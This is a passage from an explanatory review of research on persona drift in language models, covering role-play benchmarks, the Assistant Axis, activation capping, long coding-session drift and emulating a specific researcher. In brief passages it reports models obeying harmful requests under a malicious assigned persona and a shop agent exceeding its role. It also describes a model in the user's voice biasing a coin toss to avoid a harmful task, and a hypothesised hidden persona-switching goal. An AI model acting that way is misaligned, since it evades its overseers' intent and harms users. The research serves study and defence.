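Luo and Laban used this to test how a scaffold should label the history when two models talk to each other. In the usual format, a simulated client could take on the role of the adviser it was talking to. Human raters found such role confusion in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. Relabeling every message as the model's own or its partner's eliminated the confusion in their sample and reduced the measured drift by 0.006 to 0.042. The conversations in that test had at most 20 messages.

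The distance takes little computation, but it compares the model only with its own first answers. If an emulation of Okkonen misstates her values at the start and repeats the mistake for a thousand steps, the distance stays close to zero. The distance also has no direction, so it can't distinguish reversion from a move toward some other character. An auditor could fix this by also measuring the distance to a no-persona model's answers, much as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with personality traits.

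The method also assumes that paraphrases have nearly the same embedding, but two opposite opinions about company self-testing may have similar embeddings too, because they share most of their words. The three direct questions may also not detect the fading in unprompted conversation that Leins and colleagues describe.

### Results for newer models

The models that played Gaston date from 2025, and stronger ones still drift. Leins and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 in 1,200 conversations in which the model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Four judge models scored 18 symptoms every few turns without seeing the persona description. The portrayal drifted within 14 replies, and corrective prompts slowed the drift but didn't stop it. The researchers used only students with moderate or strong symptoms, because earlier work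 had found negligible drift for students with mild symptoms and for a default persona. A character who already behaves much like the assistant changes less when the model reverts to its usual behavior.

Longer tests exist for stories, though they check facts more than manner. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had models narrate interactive versions of 100 films for up to 100 turns. A second model played a difficult participant who tried to skip ahead or deny what had happened, and the story ended at the first confirmed contradiction or broken plot rule. Only 42% of stories narrated by GPT-5.2, the best performer, survived 20 turns, or a failure rate of about 4% per turn. An emulated researcher also has to stay consistent about facts, such as which experiments it has already run, but it would rarely face an opponent trying to confuse it.

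Most role-play tests are also designed as if a character should never change. *PHASE-Tree* (2026) introduces a benchmark with dialogue from *Friends*, *The Office*, *Star Trek* and *Harry Potter*, in which the model has to write a character's next line as the character would say it at that point in the story. A character who matures over several seasons would seem to have drifted if measured against a fixed profile, and so would a researcher who learned from her own experiments.

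### From Gaston to a less documented person

Well-known characters make it easier to see which way a model drifts. People broadly agree on how Gaston talks, and he is so unlike a chatbot that a judge can easily tell when the model starts to sound like an assistant again. This tendency probably comes from the model's training, so it should affect a simulated researcher too.

The speed of the drift is much harder to generalize from famous characters to obscure people. Famous characters appear many times in training data, in scripts, reviews and fan fiction, so Gaston's name alone can draw on a lot of information stored in the weights. For a researcher with a few dozen papers, most of the information about her habits may be in the prompt, where other text can dilute it, so her persona could fade sooner than Gaston's. But her manner is closer to the assistant's, and her persona conflicts less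 with safety training than a murderous computer's does, which would both slow the drift and make it harder to notice. No study has compared famous characters with obscure people over a long conversation, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

Real people are also less predictable than characters written around a few strong traits. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) built personas from people who answered a large American survey, many of whom held views that didn't fit their type, like a climate activist who favors nuclear power. Before any special training, three small models predicted an average of only 27% to 29% of the answers. On politics all three scored exactly 13.8%, which suggests that they gave the same stock answers for every persona. A new training method raised the averages to between 38% and 41%.

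These were survey questions rather than long conversations, but a drifting model presumably falls back on the same stock answers. Tests of an emulated researcher should therefore concentrate on questions where she disagrees with most of her colleagues, because the default assistant would probably give the same answer as her where she shares the common view.

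## The direction in a model's activations that marks the default assistant

The studies of fictional characters scored what a model wrote, but researchers who have a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Lu and colleagues found a direction in these activations that tracks how closely a model resembles its default assistant persona. This direction is a poor measure of whether a model is still imitating one particular researcher, because researchers as a group already lie close to the assistant along it.

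### Traits as directions

A model represents each token as a point in an internal space with several thousand dimensions. The point's coordinates are called activations, and the model updates them at each of several dozen layers before it predicts the next token. Many concepts correspond to directions in this space. A point's distance along a direction is its projection, and a larger projection generally means that the corresponding concept has more influence on what the model writes.

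In 2025 Chen and colleagues used this to find persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. They prompted a model to show a trait, prompted it again to suppress the trait, and subtracted the average activations. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) gives the formula for layer *l* as

$$v_l = \overline{a_l}(Y^+) - \overline{a_l}(Y^-)$$

where *Y*<sup>+</sup> are the responses that show the trait, *Y*<sup>−</sup> the responses that suppress it, and the bars denote averages over tokens. Whatever the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, mostly cancels out. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues found seven such vectors in two small models, for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor. Adding a vector to the activations while the model writes brings out the trait, and subtracting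 it has the opposite effect. Researchers call this steering, and it shows that the directions affect behavior rather than merely accompanying it.

### From 275 characters to one axis

Lu and colleagues extended the method from single traits to whole characters in three models with public weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt they asked the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, which produced 1,200 responses per role.

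A judge model then checked how fully each response took on the role. The researchers discarded responses that showed no trace of the role and averaged the activations over the rest, with one average for full role-play and another for responses in which the model still called itself an AI. A role could thus yield two vectors, and each model had between 377 and 463 in total. The researchers also collected 1,200 responses in which each model answered as itself.

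Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies most, and so on. Four of these directions, called components, accounted for 70% of the variance between characters in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The characters fell in nearly the same order on the first component in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The default assistant was almost at the edge of this component but somewhere in the middle of the others.

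The first component thus seems to measure resemblance to the assistant. This might not hold in every model, so the researchers defined the Assistant Axis directly, as a contrast:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} r_i$$

Here *ā*<sub>default</sub> is the model's average activation when it acts as itself, and *r<sub>i</sub>* are the vectors of the *R* fully played roles. At each model's middle layer, the axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component, where 1 means the same direction.

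Assistant training does not seem to create this structure. For Gemma, the researchers could compare the finished model with its base model, which had only learned to predict text, and they found a similarity of 0.93 between the first components. When they steered base models toward the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" by describing the work of a therapist or consultant. Much of the default assistant's character apparently comes from helpful professionals in the training data.

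### Where a researcher falls

Models usually still call themselves an AI when playing roles near the assistant end of the direction, such as "researcher". When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it replied that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it somewhat away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Under similar steering, a model playing an economist claimed a childhood in São Paulo. Steering further made the models theatrical and mystical, whatever their role.

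Steering a model away from the assistant along this axis removes the assistant's identity, but the model replaces it with a stock character, such as Alex Carter. This makes it difficult to emulate a particular researcher by steering alone. An emulation of Okkonen needs her career and opinions, which have to come from a prompt or from training.

The axis would also be a weak test of whether Okkonen's persona has persisted. If her persona starts close to the assistant, a complete reversion will barely change the projection. Much of what distinguishes her may also lie in other directions. In Qwen, for example, the third component runs roughly from empathetic to blunt and is perpendicular to the first by construction, so she could lose all her bluntness with little change on the first component. Two characters can also share a position on the axis but differ greatly in other ways. "Angel" and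 "demon" lie at similar distances from the assistant, yet the demon complied with harmful requests considerably more often.

Another experiment suggests that the default assistant has trouble telling its own text from that of similar personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) tested which personas' writing the assistant would claim as its own. The further a persona's activations were from the assistant's, the less often the assistant claimed that persona's text, with a correlation of −0.88. The assistant might therefore mistake an emulated researcher's notes for its own from the first step.

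### Which conversations move a model

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. They wrote five user personas for each domain and generated 20 topics per persona, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. After each turn, they averaged the activations over the reply and projected the average onto the axis.

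All three models stayed within the assistant's usual range during coding and writing conversations, although Ding and colleagues found substantial drift in some models over much longer coding sessions. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that pressed the models about their own awareness, moved them well away from the assistant. The messages that caused this drift asked for accounts of inner experience, disclosed emotional distress or demanded a particular literary voice. Technical questions and requests for checklists or edits kept the models where they were.

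The models had no system prompt in these conversations and no assigned persona, so the experiment could not measure reversion.

The researchers opened one conversation with Qwen by assigning it an unscrupulous character, a tactic some people use to misuse models. Qwen's projection began far from the assistant's range, fell when the user asked about the character's past, and rose when the user asked for ordinary explanations. After enough explanations, the projection was back in the assistant's range, and Qwen, which had complied with the earlier harmful requests, refused the next one about half the time. The same effect may explain why the fictional characters faded faster during everyday tasks than during interviews.

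### Whether drift accumulates

Lu and colleagues tested whether a persona erodes a little with every turn or simply responds to whatever the model has just read. They converted about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings and used them to predict the model's position on the axis in its next reply. The messages accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (an *R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous reply.

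Two simple equations show why this tells against slow accumulation. Let *z<sub>t</sub>* be the position at turn *t*, *g*(*u<sub>t</sub>*) the effect of the latest message and *e<sub>t</sub>* random noise. If drift accumulates, then

$$z_t = z_{t-1} + g(u_t) + e_t$$

and the message determines the size of the step. It should predict the change well and the position badly, since the position is the sum of every step so far. If the model only responds to the latest message, then

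$$z_t = g(u_t) + e_t$$

and the message should predict the position well. It should predict the change badly, because the change also depends on the previous message and on two lots of noise. Suppose that messages explain 65% of the variation in position and that the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, a figure assumed here for illustration. The second equation then implies an *R*² of about 0.12 for the change, close to the 0.10 that the researchers measured.

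If this is right, drift is easier to reverse than the word suggests. A model that has drifted from the assistant persona during an emotional conversation should return to it when the user asks for help with a spreadsheet. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, therapy and philosophy conversations made the model "steadily drift away from the Assistant". That can be consistent with the regression, because a model that responds only to the latest message will also move steadily if the user's messages become steadily more intense.

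However, the regression is weaker evidence than it seems. It appears to pool all four domains, so some of its accuracy may come from distinguishing therapy messages from coding messages. It would also miss a small, constant drift, because large swings between replies would hide it. And in the conversation with the unscrupulous character, Qwen needed several ordinary questions to return to the assistant's range, so the earlier context evidently still affected it.

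A more basic reason for caution is that the default assistant is stored in the weights, so later text can't dilute it the way it can dilute a persona set by a prompt. The regression doesn't contradict the attention-based explanations of Xiang and of Li and colleagues, because the models in it had no system prompt whose influence could fade. An emulated researcher's persona, if set by a prompt, could fade slowly even if the default assistant does not.

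Tanner (2026) argues in *Measuring What Persists* that the latest message may largely determine each reply while the rule that turns messages into replies slowly changes as the context grows. Researchers can detect such a change by asking the same question at different context lengths, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did. Tanner ran this test on Ada, a research assistant that runs on Claude Sonnet and has a detailed written identity. At first, Ada's distinctive answers faded because the filler text repeated the same passage over and over. With varied filler, Ada's pattern of answers showed no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens.

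The content of the context mattered much more than its length. After ten turns of conversation history that pressured Ada to be agreeable, its characteristic answers disappeared, and supplying its identity description again for one turn did not bring them back. That is hard to reconcile with a model that responds only to the latest message. Ada is only one agent, evaluated by its own author, and bureaucratic filler is not much like a research run, where the agent reads its own notes and results. But the experiment suggests that an auditor should worry less about a run's length than about its content.

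### Holding a model to the assistant

Lu and colleagues also developed a way to keep a model near its default persona, which they call activation capping. It sets a minimum projection on the Assistant Axis and raises any activation that falls short:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection and *τ* is the minimum. In a two-dimensional example, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8), *τ* = 3 and *h* = (1, 2). The projection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, which is 0.8 below the minimum. The formula therefore adds 0.8*v*, or (0.48, 0.64), and the new activation (1.48, 2.64) has a projection of exactly 3. An activation with a projection of 3.5 would not change.

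The researchers set the minimum near the average for the default assistant and applied it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to prompts that assign a malicious persona fell by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

The same method would distort a simulated individual such as Okkonen if she is less assistant-like than the minimum allows, because capping would push her toward the assistant at every token she writes. In the conversation with the unscrupulous character, the capped Qwen still accepted the role but steered the user toward ethical alternatives. That is desirable in such a character, but a laboratory that wants harsh criticism of its safety plan might get more diplomatic feedback than the real Okkonen would give. A provider that caps its models for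 good safety reasons could make them worse at emulating people.

Replacing min with max in the formula turns the floor into a ceiling, which would stop a model from becoming too much like the assistant. But the ceiling wouldn't make the model more like Okkonen, and the model could easily end up like Alex Carter instead.

### Why a model might settle on the assistant

The axis shows where the default assistant lies but does not explain why a model would return there. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes, as an explanation, that assistant training refines one of the many characters a model can already simulate, and that chatbot users are mostly talking to that character. Part of the evidence is that the axis is similar in base and finished models, which suggests that training selects an existing kind of character rather than building one from nothing.

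On this theory, a model with a persona prompt is working out which character is most likely to be speaking. Marks and colleagues compare the effect of training to Bayesian updating, in which evidence shifts the odds between hypotheses. Applied to a single run with context *c*, the same idea gives

$$\frac{P(\text{Okkonen} \mid c)}{P(\text{assistant} \mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{Okkonen})}{P(\text{assistant})} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{Okkonen})}{P(c \mid \text{assistant})}$$

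Training has made the assistant very likely in any exchange between a user and a model, so the context has to supply strong evidence for Okkonen. Suppose her description and early replies put the odds at 20 to 1 in her favor, and each routine reply after that is one the assistant would be 10% more likely to write than she would. The odds then fall below even after 32 replies. These numbers are invented, but they show how a model could drift from a persona without any single reply breaking character. The example also gives old replies as much weight as new ones, and the regression is evidence against that kind of accumulation. The theory explains which character a model returns to better than it explains how fast the model returns.

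The assistant can also influence text meant to come from someone else. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message in the user's voice, in which a coin toss would decide whether the model got a harmless probability puzzle or a harmful programming task. The model assigned a probability of 88% to the outcome that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other. Across many versions of the experiment, the base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. An emulated researcher might likewise make choices that suit the assistant, even while writing entirely in character.

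Marks and colleagues discuss the objection that training may add something that is not a character. A model could learn a mechanism that switches between personas to serve a goal that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged. Whether Okkonen persists would then depend on what training rewarded, not on how plausible she is. If training rewarded completing tasks, the model might drop her whenever her stubbornness got in the way. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training of this kind could weaken the theory, although they had seen no sign of that during 2025. The objection matters for long autonomous runs because models capable of them have had a great deal of such training, whereas Lu and colleagues tested older models that had no training in extended reasoning or had that mode switched off.

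It is also unclear whether a simulated individual can itself be a state that a model settles into. Beckmann and Butlin reserve the word "persona" for stable profiles that recur in different contexts, and suggest that many of the characters a model can play may not qualify. The default assistant qualifies, as does a malicious persona that appears when developers train a model on narrow bad behavior such as writing insecure code. A simulated researcher defined only by a prompt may not be stable in this way.

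### Tracking an assigned persona's own direction

The obvious remedy is to find a direction for the assigned persona and track that instead. No study has done this for a specific person over a long run. The closest, *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), examines models that play the user to test other chatbots. These models tend to be too polite and cooperative, like the default assistant.

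The researchers took 720 real conversations and had the model reflect on each one twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They subtracted the average assistant activations from the average user activations to get a direction for the user role. They then had Qwen 3.5 9B play the user in 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages and measured its projection on this direction at every message. The projection declined over the conversations under all four kinds of prompt they tried. This is the best evidence yet from a model's activations that it gradually loses an assigned role. However, users also say different things late in a conversation than early on, and the study did not separate the effect of that change from loss of the role.

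The study also shows why a generic direction is a poor substitute for a personal one. Steering the model toward the user role made its messages more like those of real users when it had no description of the individual. When it had one, strong steering lowered the similarity to the real person from 3.49 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. A judge model compared conversations at four steering strengths and most often ranked the strongest last at expressing the person's profile. Simulated students under strong steering also expressed doubt in 57% of their messages, compared with 34% for real students. Steering an emulation of Okkonen toward "researcher" could similarly exaggerate the traits of a researcher and make the emulation less like Okkonen.

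A laboratory with access to a model's weights could instead compare Okkonen with a typical colleague by having the model answer the same questions under each description and subtracting the average activations. The result would isolate what distinguishes her from other researchers. Internal measurements can at least detect failures of this general kind. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) found that the activations of an agent playing the chief executive of a simulated software company differed depending on whether it kept to its role or overstepped it.

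However, the direction may not keep its meaning. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) had a model play both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious. The model's internal representation of which statements were factual flipped back and forth with the side it was playing. A direction for Okkonen computed at step 1 might therefore measure something else by step 1,000. The laboratory could check for this by recomputing the direction late in the run, using the same questions, and testing whether it still separates answers that sound like Okkonen from answers that don't.

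## Long coding sessions with tools

Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to the default assistant, but their conversations lasted at most 15 turns. Coding agents run for much longer and spend most of that time calling tools. Ding and colleagues built a benchmark, ContextEcho, from real sessions of this kind and found that many models sound less like the default assistant after reading a session. The shift appears early and does not grow, and its size depends heavily on the model and the judge. Ding and colleagues did not assign the models a persona, so their results don't directly show how long an emulated researcher would stay in character.

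### Questioning a copy of the session

Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions, 32 from Claude Code and 25 from Codex. The sessions contain 12,210 user turns, and 42 sessions include at least one compaction. Most sessions are software engineering, but eight are research or manuscript writing, which is closer to what an emulated researcher would do.

Ding and colleagues copy the context at a chosen step, ask a question in the copy, record the reply and discard the copy. This leaves the original session unchanged, as in the tests of fictional characters by Luz de Araujo and colleagues.

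Most of the results come from five questions about coding, such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs. Another twenty questions cover identity, experiences, preferences and the model's relationship with the user. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gives 3 points to a reply that disclaims personal preferences or experiences and 0 to one that claims them without hedging.

A long context might change a model's replies whatever it contains. As a control, the researchers ask the same questions after filler, which is meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns as the real session. The drift gap for model *M* at step *t* is

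$$\Delta(t, M) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(\bar{J}^{\,\text{filler}}_{t,p} - \bar{J}^{\,\text{real}}_{t,p}\right)$$

where *P* is the set of questions and the two *J̄* terms are the average scores on question *p* after filler and after the real session. A positive gap means that the real session made the replies less like the assistant's.

The table shows one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at step 8,800 of the 9,643-step session, with ten replies per question in each condition.

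| Question | After filler | After the real session | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite programming language | 2.80 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Ever debugged a really frustrating problem | 3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| Most beautiful kind of code | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Ever tired of helping with bugs | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| What it would redesign about itself | 1.90 | 1.50 | 0.40 |

The differences total 5.90, which divided by five gives a gap of 1.18. Half of that gap comes from the question about frustrating problems. After filler, the model always denied having had such an experience, and after thousands of steps of real work, it always claimed one. The claim is arguably accurate, since the context was a long record of debugging. Some of what the benchmark counts as drift may therefore be the model correctly describing what it has just read.

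In most of the tests, each question began with a request to set the coding task aside, which might have encouraged a chatty reply. The replies in the table came without that request, so the request does not explain the shift.

### An early shift that does not build up

Ding and colleagues questioned 23 models from ten organizations about this session. They questioned 22 of the models at 12 points and the other at one point. Seventeen models shifted by at least 0.30. The table shows part of the range.

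| Model | After filler | After the real session | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | +0.65 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.38 | 1.73 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 2.95 | 2.57 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

A gap near zero can mean that a model kept an assistant's manner, as Llama 3.3 did, or that its score after filler was already too low to fall much further, as with Opus 4.1, which scored only 0.88. Ding and colleagues call the Opus 4.1 result the most pressing open question in their data, and this floor on the scale may explain much of it.

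Neither a model's developer nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted the size of the gap. Later tests on ten sessions included newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of +0.04 in July 2026, while Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20 in September, the largest in the study. In the September tests, Claude Fable 5.1 shifted by +0.16 and GPT-6 by +0.01, compared with +0.49 for GPT-5.5 in July. A laboratory could not assume that an emulation would behave the same way after moving to a newer model.

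The shift affects a model's manner more than how it describes itself. In six models that drifted, answers about coding and about the user moved by about 0.6 points, but answers to questions such as "Who are you?" moved by only 0.09. Answers to factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, showed no gap in 21 of 22 models. Sonnet 4.5 also shifted outside coding, by 0.37 in a session of manuscript writing and by 0.62 in one of other document work.

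The researchers questioned four Claude models at eight points in the first 1,500 steps to find out when the shift begins. Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 at step 1. Haiku 4.5's gap rose from 0.24 at step 1 to 0.64 at step 5, and Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.04 at step 5 to 0.68 at step 25. Opus 4.1 never shifted clearly. Across all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly larger in the first third of a session than in the last.

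If drift means a change over a run, a shift already present at step 1 is hard to call drift. Sessions from unrelated projects, and real sessions with their contents shuffled, produced shifts within 0.02 points of the one produced by the session itself. The shift therefore seems to reflect the difference between reading real agentic work in general and reading nonsense, rather than what happened in a particular session.

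The shift also had little chance to build up, because most tests gave the model a window of about 30,000 characters instead of the whole session. The context therefore did not grow between the middle and the end of a run. In a repeat of the measurement with full contexts, the gap changed by only 0.01 from start to end (95% confidence interval −0.17 to +0.18). This rules out a large buildup but not a modest one.

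### Compaction and reminders

If a long context caused the shift, shortening it by compaction should reduce the shift. Over 169 compactions, the average gap changed by −0.03, with an interval from −0.074 to +0.019. The average gap in these sessions was 0.165, so the result rules out a complete reset but not a reduction of almost half.

The timing of the questions could also hide a reset. In the session used to compare the 23 models, the researchers questioned the model 100 steps after each compaction, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 had first shifted within 25 steps. Compaction might briefly restore the assistant's manner before the next few tool outputs change it again. In a long run, the practical result would be the same as if no reset had occurred.

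A short reminder has a much larger effect. Ding and colleagues inserted two scripted exchanges, about 78 tokens in total, between the session and the question. The first describes the model as an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user. The second shows a terse reply to a request for a command. They compared this reminder with several alternatives on ten sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.

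| Text inserted before the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| The reminder | 2.91 |
| The reminder's instructions given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

The three irrelevant exchanges have the same structure as the reminder but don't mention identity or preferences. They produced between 26% and 45% of the reminder's improvement, so any brief, orderly exchange seems to partly reverse the drift. The rest of the improvement mainly shows that the model can follow a recent instruction, since the reminder tells the model that it has no preferences and the questions that follow are about its preferences.

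The score was still near the top of the scale about 100 messages after the identity reminder, whereas the benefit of restating the session's original goal faded. Four Claude models scored 0.15 to 0.43 points lower when the identity reminder was in the system prompt than when the reminder exchange was in the recent conversation.

This suggests an easy measure for an emulated researcher. The scaffold could repeat the persona description in a new message about every hundred steps. No one has tested this with an assigned persona. A provider that inserted the reminder as written would be telling an emulation of Okkonen that it has no opinions, which is the opposite of what the laboratory wants.

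### How far to trust the size of the shift

The average gap of +0.165 across all 57 sessions is for one model, Claude Sonnet 5, and amounts to 5.5% of the scale. Its sign depends on the judge. Averages from five judge models ranged from −0.116 (a GPT model) to +0.166 (Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main judge). The consensus of all five was +0.037, and the consensus of the Claude and GPT judges alone was indistinguishable from zero, so it is unclear whether Sonnet 5 shifts at all.

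The evidence is much better for models with large gaps. Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 shifted more than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 according to every judge. In a larger check of Haiku 4.5 at one point in a session, the gap was 0.90 with Sonnet 4.6 as judge and 0.82 with GPT-5. Qwen3-32B, scored by a judge from another family, had an average gap of 0.469 and shifted in all 57 sessions. Counts of phrases such as "as an AI" and "my favorite" also separate the two kinds of reply without any judge.

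An auditor who asks an emulated researcher a handful of questions only once could easily get the direction of drift wrong. In an early check with one reply to each of five questions, both judges gave DeepSeek V3 a gap of −1.00. With 25 replies per question, one judge gave it a gap of +0.44 and the other +0.54. The early check also had some empty replies, which may have contributed to the difference.

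The size of the gap also depends on the control. For Sonnet 5, it was 0.684 when measured against a fresh chat, several times larger than against filler, so filler alone evidently moves the model some way from its usual manner. The larger figure is closer to what a user would notice when opening a new chat after a day of debugging, but the smaller one better isolates the effect of real work.

A more serious weakness is that all 23 models read the same Claude Code session, which none of them had produced. Language models tend to continue a text in its style, so a GPT or Mistral model may have been imitating Claude rather than losing its own manner. In the same model, Claude Code sessions also caused about twice as much shift as Codex sessions. This fits the imitation explanation, but the two groups of sessions differ in other ways. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that drift on a model's own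 transcript remains untested for all 23.

An emulated researcher would mostly read its own output. If persona drift is largely imitation, a persona that starts strong might sustain itself. But an agent's context also contains file listings, error messages and search results, which aren't written in any persona's voice.

It is also uncertain whether a change of register affects the work. When told late in the real session to output one command and nothing else, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a reply 13.8 times as long as the one it wrote after filler. The session had no effect when the instructions fixed every character of the output. It also helped three models choose the details of their next tool call, but mostly when the next step belonged to the same task. Ding and colleagues therefore attribute the benefit to knowledge of the task rather than to the change in register. A small trial on new programming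 tasks found no consistent harm.

### Why activation readings seem to disagree

Ding and colleagues point out that their sessions are far longer than the coding conversations in which Lu and colleagues found little movement. But length can't be the main reason their results differ, because several models shifted within 25 steps, and one at step 1.

The researchers also ran an experiment on Qwen 3 32B that bears on the disagreement. The coding context had lowered the model's projection on the Assistant Axis compared with a fresh chat. They steered the model back toward the assistant at three strengths and asked the coding questions again. The projection recovered smoothly, but the replies did not become more assistant-like, and their average score fell by 0.24.

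The researchers steered only one model, at one layer, and did not check whether steering made the replies less fluent. They tested so few steering strengths that the apparent trend in the scores could be chance. But restoring the projection clearly did not restore the register, so neither measurement can replace the other.

The two studies probably measure different things at different moments. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while models were helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues interrupt the work to ask a personal question. Lu and colleagues found that questions about a model's inner life were among those that moved models away from the assistant. A model could therefore stay in the assistant's range while fixing a bug and leave it when someone asks whether it is tired.

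The scoring adds to the difference. Reviewers and consultants lie near the assistant end of the axis, and a consultant can have a favorite programming language, but on ContextEcho's scale, naming a favorite without a hedge scores 0. Neither study tracked activations through a long session with tool use, which would be the most direct way to settle the matter.

### Working habits and an assigned persona

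Developers train agents by rewarding them for completing tasks with tools. That training could instill working habits, such as running the standard tests first, that persist no matter which persona the system prompt specifies.

No study found so far directly compares how well a model keeps to a persona with and without tools, or before and after this training. The closest controlled experiment is *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026). They built three investigation games with the same structure but different stories, about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. At each turn the agent could read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move. Three models played each game with ten personas, such as "methodical and thorough", for 1,890 sessions in total.

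The story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. Models read more documents when fixing computers, talked more when investigating disease and ran more tests when solving a theft. In two of the three models, extra talking in the disease game and extra testing in the theft game were associated with lower success.

Within a single game, one model's success rate still ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But a classifier trained to recognize the ten personas from their behavior in one game identified only 10.4% correctly in another, which is about chance. An emulated researcher may therefore be distinctive on one kind of task and lose that distinctiveness when the task changes.

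Personas carried over best between games when they described concrete actions. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" talked more than average in every game, while one inclined to high-level thinking showed no consistent pattern. When Wang and colleagues removed the action words from a persona that had carried over well, its consistency across games fell by 95%. A description of Okkonen should therefore say that, before running any benchmark, she builds the smallest case in which a method ought to fail. Calling her skeptical would probably do much less to keep her behavior consistent.

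The experiment is an indirect test because the agents chose from a menu and the models were older ones, including GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues also attribute the habits to stereotypes in the pretraining text, not to training with tools. However, the persona had little time to fade, since the scaffold cleared the context between stages and the prompt included reminders of the persona, and the setting still influenced the agents' choices more than the persona did.

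Other evidence suggests that personas change how a model talks more readily than what it does. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that assigned traits appeared reliably in models' self-descriptions, but their behavior on tasks mostly didn't show whether they had a persona. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) asked one model the same questions as a skeptical character and as an earnest one. The characters sounded very different but gave nearly the same core advice, though the skeptic added precautions such as documenting evidence before complaining about a coworker. Each character answered each question only once.

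Their other project, a system that searches an archive of about 6,900 documents, is designed to avoid this problem. The designers dropped their named characters because a legal scholar and a Socratic questioner would probably run almost the same searches. Each replacement agent has rules for where to start searching, how to word a query and what to ignore. Brennan and Cheong have not reported whether these agents find different documents.

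Two Anthropic trials gave agents more freedom to act. In one, *Project Deal* (2026), agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees, following instructions from short interviews. One employee asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy, and the agent kept it up in its listings and haggling. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, once the researchers accounted for higher asking prices. However, considerable noise could hide an effect on prices, whereas the cowboy style was easy to observe in a single agent.

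In the other trial, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a model played Seymour Cash, the chief executive of a small office shop, whose job included curbing unwise discounts. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems. This would fit with trained habits overriding a role, but the trial did not compare models with different training, and more forceful prompts later fixed some of the problems.

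The best counterevidence comes from *Agents with Feelings?*, in which Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026) gave teams of coding agents different personalities and emotions. When all the agents on a team shared a profile, teams with the best profile solved 7.1 to 11.3 percentage points more problems than teams with the worst, depending on the model. Fearful and highly conscientious teams also revised their code more often, but their results weren't consistently better. Some of the gap between profiles is probably due to chance, because the comparison picks the best and worst of many. Even so, a persona can evidently change how agents program, though they may not program as the described person would.

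ContextEcho leaves the question open because it tested models only in their default character. It did find that real work makes many models more likely to state opinions, so an emulation that has lost Okkonen entirely might still sound opinionated at step 1,000. An auditor would have to check whether the opinions are hers.

A laboratory could test the effect of tools directly by giving Okkonen and the model the same research decisions. Let *F* be the share of decisions on which the model agrees with her. The laboratory would measure it with and without her persona, once in a plain chat and once with tools, and calculate

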